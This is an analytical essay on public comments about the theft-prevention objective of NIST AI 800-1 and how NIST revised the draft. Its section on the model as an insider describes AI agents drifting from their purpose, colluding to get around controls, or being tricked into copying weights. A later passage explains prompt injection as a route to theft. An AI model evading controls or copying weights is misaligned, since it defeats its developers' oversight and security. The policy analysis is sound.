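Theft seems to have been a minor subject in the public comments on NIST AI 800-1. Of ten responses to the first draft, few asked for changes to Objective 3, and most concentrated on testing, open-weight models or the duties of companies other than the developer. The ten came from universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and two groups with AI companies among their members. None came from an individual AI developer, so they give little idea of what the companies that hold the weights thought of the advice.

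### Requests for stronger security

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of highly capable AI, was the most enthusiastic commenter. MIRI wrote in its *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024) that it was "especially excited" about the guidance on preventing theft, but it proposed no changes to the theft objective (Objective 3). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted more detail. The public summary of its *Response to the RFC* mentions "several changes" to the objective without listing them.

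Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, made more specific requests in their *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*. They proposed a new sentence for Practice 2.2, which covers the developer's plans for managing misuse risk. It would have told developers to consider physical, cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards, and how these complement one another. They took the idea of naming physical security from a 2023 G7 code of conduct. Considering the safeguards together makes sense because a thief will look for the weakest. Someone with a stolen password can get around a locked server room, and an engineer who is allowed to log in can get around both the lock and the login system.

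The GovAI researchers also wanted developers to choose their cloud companies carefully, because another customer of the same company might attempt a side-channel attack, inferring the developer's secrets from traces such as how long a computation takes. Schuett and colleagues suggested that a responsible provider might secure weights against theft, check the identity of customers who order large training runs, and keep records that help investigators trace an incident. Such records could be very important if a developer discovers a theft months later. The identity checks would be less effective against a thief, who already has a trained model and needs far less computing power to run or fine-tune it than training one would take.

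### The model as an insider

In the second round of comments, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) endorsed NIST's advice on insider threats and proposed treating the AI model itself as one. Steve Kelly, the think tank's chief trust officer, was thinking of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. He wrote that an agent with legitimate access might drift from its intended purpose, and might even collude with other agents to get around controls. He described research on the problem as underdeveloped.

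Kelly didn't discuss weights, but the idea applies to them. An agent that writes code on a developer's network may have the permissions needed to steal them. An outsider could trick the agent into copying the weights, which would still be deliberate theft by a person. If an agent copied them without anyone intending it, the case would be harder to fit into guidance on deliberate misuse.

Kelly suggested that the topic might belong under Objective 6, on monitoring and responding to misuse. For theft, Objective 3 seems a better place, because a developer may use an agent internally long before releasing it. Objective 3's measures also carry over easily to agents, since a developer can restrict an agent's access to the weights, or require a person's approval before the agent opens them, much as it would for an employee.

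### Thresholds and halting development

In the first draft, NIST told developers to halt when the risk of theft exceeded their own thresholds. Schuett and colleagues pointed out that NIST mostly used "risk threshold" for a risk of harm, but in Practice 3.2 applied it to the risk of theft, which they saw as one factor contributing to harm. A limit on theft alone would treat two models with a 2% chance of theft the same, even if only one of them could help someone build a weapon.

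They also thought risk estimates were too unreliable to base deployment decisions on. They preferred to use risk thresholds mainly for setting *capability* thresholds, and otherwise as one input into a broader judgment. Under a capability threshold, a developer tests whether the model has a specified dangerous ability and, if it does, goes ahead only with adequate protections in place.

For theft, this could mean deciding in advance that a model needs security against criminal groups if it can give novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer would then have to check what the model can do and whether the agreed security is in place, both of which are easier than estimating the yearly probability of theft. But someone still has to decide how much security each capability requires, and that depends on who is likely to attempt a theft and how often they would succeed.

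MIRI wanted numerical limits that independent experts and the public could at least scrutinize, and that qualified third parties would ideally set or approve. Its example was a promise not to deploy a model in a way that creates more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths. This promise covers only deployment, so a developer could keep it while storing an unreleased model carelessly. If the same limit applied to theft, and a stolen copy had a 2% chance of leading to such a disaster, the developer would have to keep the chance of theft at or below 5%.

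MIRI conceded that no good methods existed for telling whether a developer had crossed such a limit. For the most severe risks, it therefore recommended an independently assessed safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

MIRI asked for "red lines", firm commitments to stop development or limit deployment if a model crosses certain capability thresholds in specific tests. These commitments would apply even to a developer with excellent security. They would complement the halt in Objective 3 but couldn't replace it, because a developer with poor security could carry on until its model crossed a line.

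### Proportion and feasibility

Schuett and colleagues worried that the definition of a dual-use foundation model would make companies overly cautious. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of the relevant type and size, few if any of which posed serious risks at the time. They suggested lighter versions of the practices for models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold from Executive Order 14110. Developers of these models could, for example, write fewer and less detailed threat profiles. The theft assessment starts from those profiles, so it would also be shorter.

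That would spare small companies a lot of work on models that few people would bother to steal. But the researchers acknowledged that computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. They also recommended extending parts of the guidance to some biological design tools, which are specialized models that may be dangerous even if they don't meet the definition. A developer of a small model with one serious capability would still need to fully assess the risk of theft.

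SIIA, the software trade group, doesn't mention theft in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), but it raises a wider concern about feasibility. It asks NIST to supply technical guidance for each practice and to call a practice "aspirational" where no such guidance exists. That label would probably apply to estimating the chance that a foreign state will steal a model, but not to much of the security advice in Objective 3, since NIST itself publishes detailed security standards.

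SIIA was concerned that lawmakers copy NIST's voluntary guidance into law, and it named Colorado's AI law as an example. A company can treat the first draft's phrase "security practices sufficient to prevent model theft" as a goal, but if a legislature made it a legal duty, any successful theft might count as a violation, however good the company's defenses were.

MIRI also thought that NIST's language was too optimistic. While SIIA wanted expectations matched to what is technically feasible, MIRI feared that unreliable tests would create a false sense of security, and argued that great uncertainty about a powerful model may be a reason not to release it widely.

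### Open-weight models

The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, criticized Objective 3 most directly. In its first-round comments, it argued that the risk of theft is "minimal or nonexistent" because many models are open by design. It also argued that NIST should not imply that models ought to be closed. It wanted the objective to call for confidentiality only when a model is proprietary, the risk of theft is significant, and the developer cannot reduce that risk by other means.

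The Alliance is right about theft, but the risk of misuse remains, because publication gives everyone what a thief would have obtained.

Several other commenters defended open models without discussing theft:

- Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) asks NIST to affirm that the guidelines should not discourage open release without evidence of marginal risk.
- Princeton CITP's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) recommends judging a release against existing models and other technology, such as search engines.
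- Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) calls for guidelines suited to both open and closed models.

The Princeton researchers wrote that giving a model more computing power when it is used might increase its offensive capabilities as much as a new generation of model would. A developer that estimates the marginal risk of theft by comparing its own model with an open-weight one should therefore give the open model as much computing power as a serious attacker could afford. Otherwise, the developer may overestimate what the attacker would gain from a theft.

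MIRI was more cautious about open release and suggested that developers offer access to powerful models through an API instead of publishing the weights, so that they can reverse the decision if a model proves more capable than expected. This approach depends heavily on preventing theft.

### Does bias make a model easier to steal?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, objected to NIST's decision to exclude bias and confabulation, a model's tendency to make things up, from the first draft. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) argued that both can affect how vulnerable a model is to theft, and that attackers can use a model's biases to reconstruct its parameters and training data. EPIC cited NIST's own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning but didn't explain how such an attack would work.

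The argument is weak for the weights. A burglar or a bribed employee can copy a fair and truthful model as easily as a prejudiced one. The extraction attack by Carlini and colleagues would also work on an unbiased model. (The "bias" that customers could add to a token's score in that attack is unrelated to prejudice.) Confabulation might even hinder distillation, since some of the answers would be false.

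EPIC's argument about training data was stronger. Models can reveal pieces of their training data, and some attacks try to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. A leak of one person's record harms that person's privacy but wouldn't help anyone rebuild the model, although theft of the whole dataset might.

EPIC asked NIST to expand Objective 3 to cover data breaches, bias injection and prompt injection, arguing that each may give an attacker information about a model or its training. Bias injection means deliberately adding bias to a model, which doesn't necessarily reveal anything about it. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. It could lead to theft if the model can reach its own weights or other confidential files, but it usually looks more like unauthorized use.

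The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, also from the first round, argues for including bias and hallucination because they affect how people misuse models and who is harmed. That is a stronger reason for including them than theft is. NIST kept the narrower scope. In its comments on the second draft, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd*, CDT accepted that one document couldn't cover every type of risk.

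### What NIST changed

NIST listed five main updates when it released the second draft, none of them about theft. It credited its commenters collectively and didn't attribute any change to a particular submission. The table compares the commenters' requests with NIST's revised text.

| First-round request | Second draft | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, cybersecurity and insider safeguards in Practice 2.2 (Schuett and colleagues) | Information security and physical security in Practice 2.2 | Close, but without insiders or how the measures work together |
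| Responsible cloud companies that secure weights (Schuett and colleagues) | Advice in Section 3 for compute providers on protecting weights | Close, but addressed to the providers |
| Confidentiality only for proprietary models with a significant risk of theft (AI Alliance) | "If necessary" in the title of Objective 3 | Weak, because the first draft already had this condition |
| Data breaches, bias injection and prompt injection in Objective 3 (EPIC) | Unauthorized access to the model, or to information that could help re-create it | Partial, covering some data breaches |
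| An "aspirational" label where technical guidance is lacking (SIIA) | A footnote acknowledging that current science may make some objectives hard to achieve fully | Similar in substance, without the label |
| Capability thresholds (Schuett and colleagues) | Practice 2.1, which pairs capabilities with protections | Partial, with no threshold |
| Numerical limits open to outside review (MIRI) | No equivalent in the practices on planning or theft | None |

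Even the close matches may be coincidences. Physical security was already in the G7 code and is a standard part of NIST's own security catalogue, so NIST had reasons to add it without hearing from GovAI's researchers. The advice to compute providers may have come from Stanford HAI, SIIA and the AI Alliance, which all asked more broadly for guidance for more of the supply chain. Once NIST wrote a section on the supply chain, cloud companies and the weights they store were an obvious topic to include.

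Some commenters claimed a degree of influence. The AI Alliance says on its website that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations", but doesn't identify them. CDT said that NIST had incorporated several of its themes. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomes changes "aligned with our earlier feedback". This wording is more careful, because commenters can't tell from the new text why NIST wrote it, even if it resembles what they asked for.

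SIIA wanted NIST to use the word "aspirational" more often, but NIST removed it from the definition of an objective. The first draft had defined every objective as "an aspirational outcome". The second changed this to "a target outcome" and put NIST's doubts about feasibility in the footnote.

NIST removed the developer's risk thresholds from its advice on halting, which fits the GovAI researchers' doubts about risk estimates. But it didn't adopt the capability thresholds they wanted instead, or the stricter limits with outside scrutiny that MIRI wanted. It also didn't add a required level of security to Objective 3.

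A smaller change affects how developers judge the harm a thief could do. Practice 4.1 of the first draft asked them to assess what an attacker could achieve with a model's weights and other tools. Stanford HAI agreed but wanted the tests to cover every way of getting more out of a finished model, including better prompts. It cited a study in which changes in prompt formatting alone moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The second draft told developers to maximize performance through prompts, added software, fine-tuning or other means. This is closer to what Stanford wanted and is suited to assessing theft, because a thief has unlimited time to experiment. However, the recommendation no longer mentions an attacker who has the weights, so developers have to work out for themselves that it applies to theft.

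NIST has not published a third draft, so the second-round comments have had no visible effect. It still has not responded to Kelly's proposal about models as insiders.
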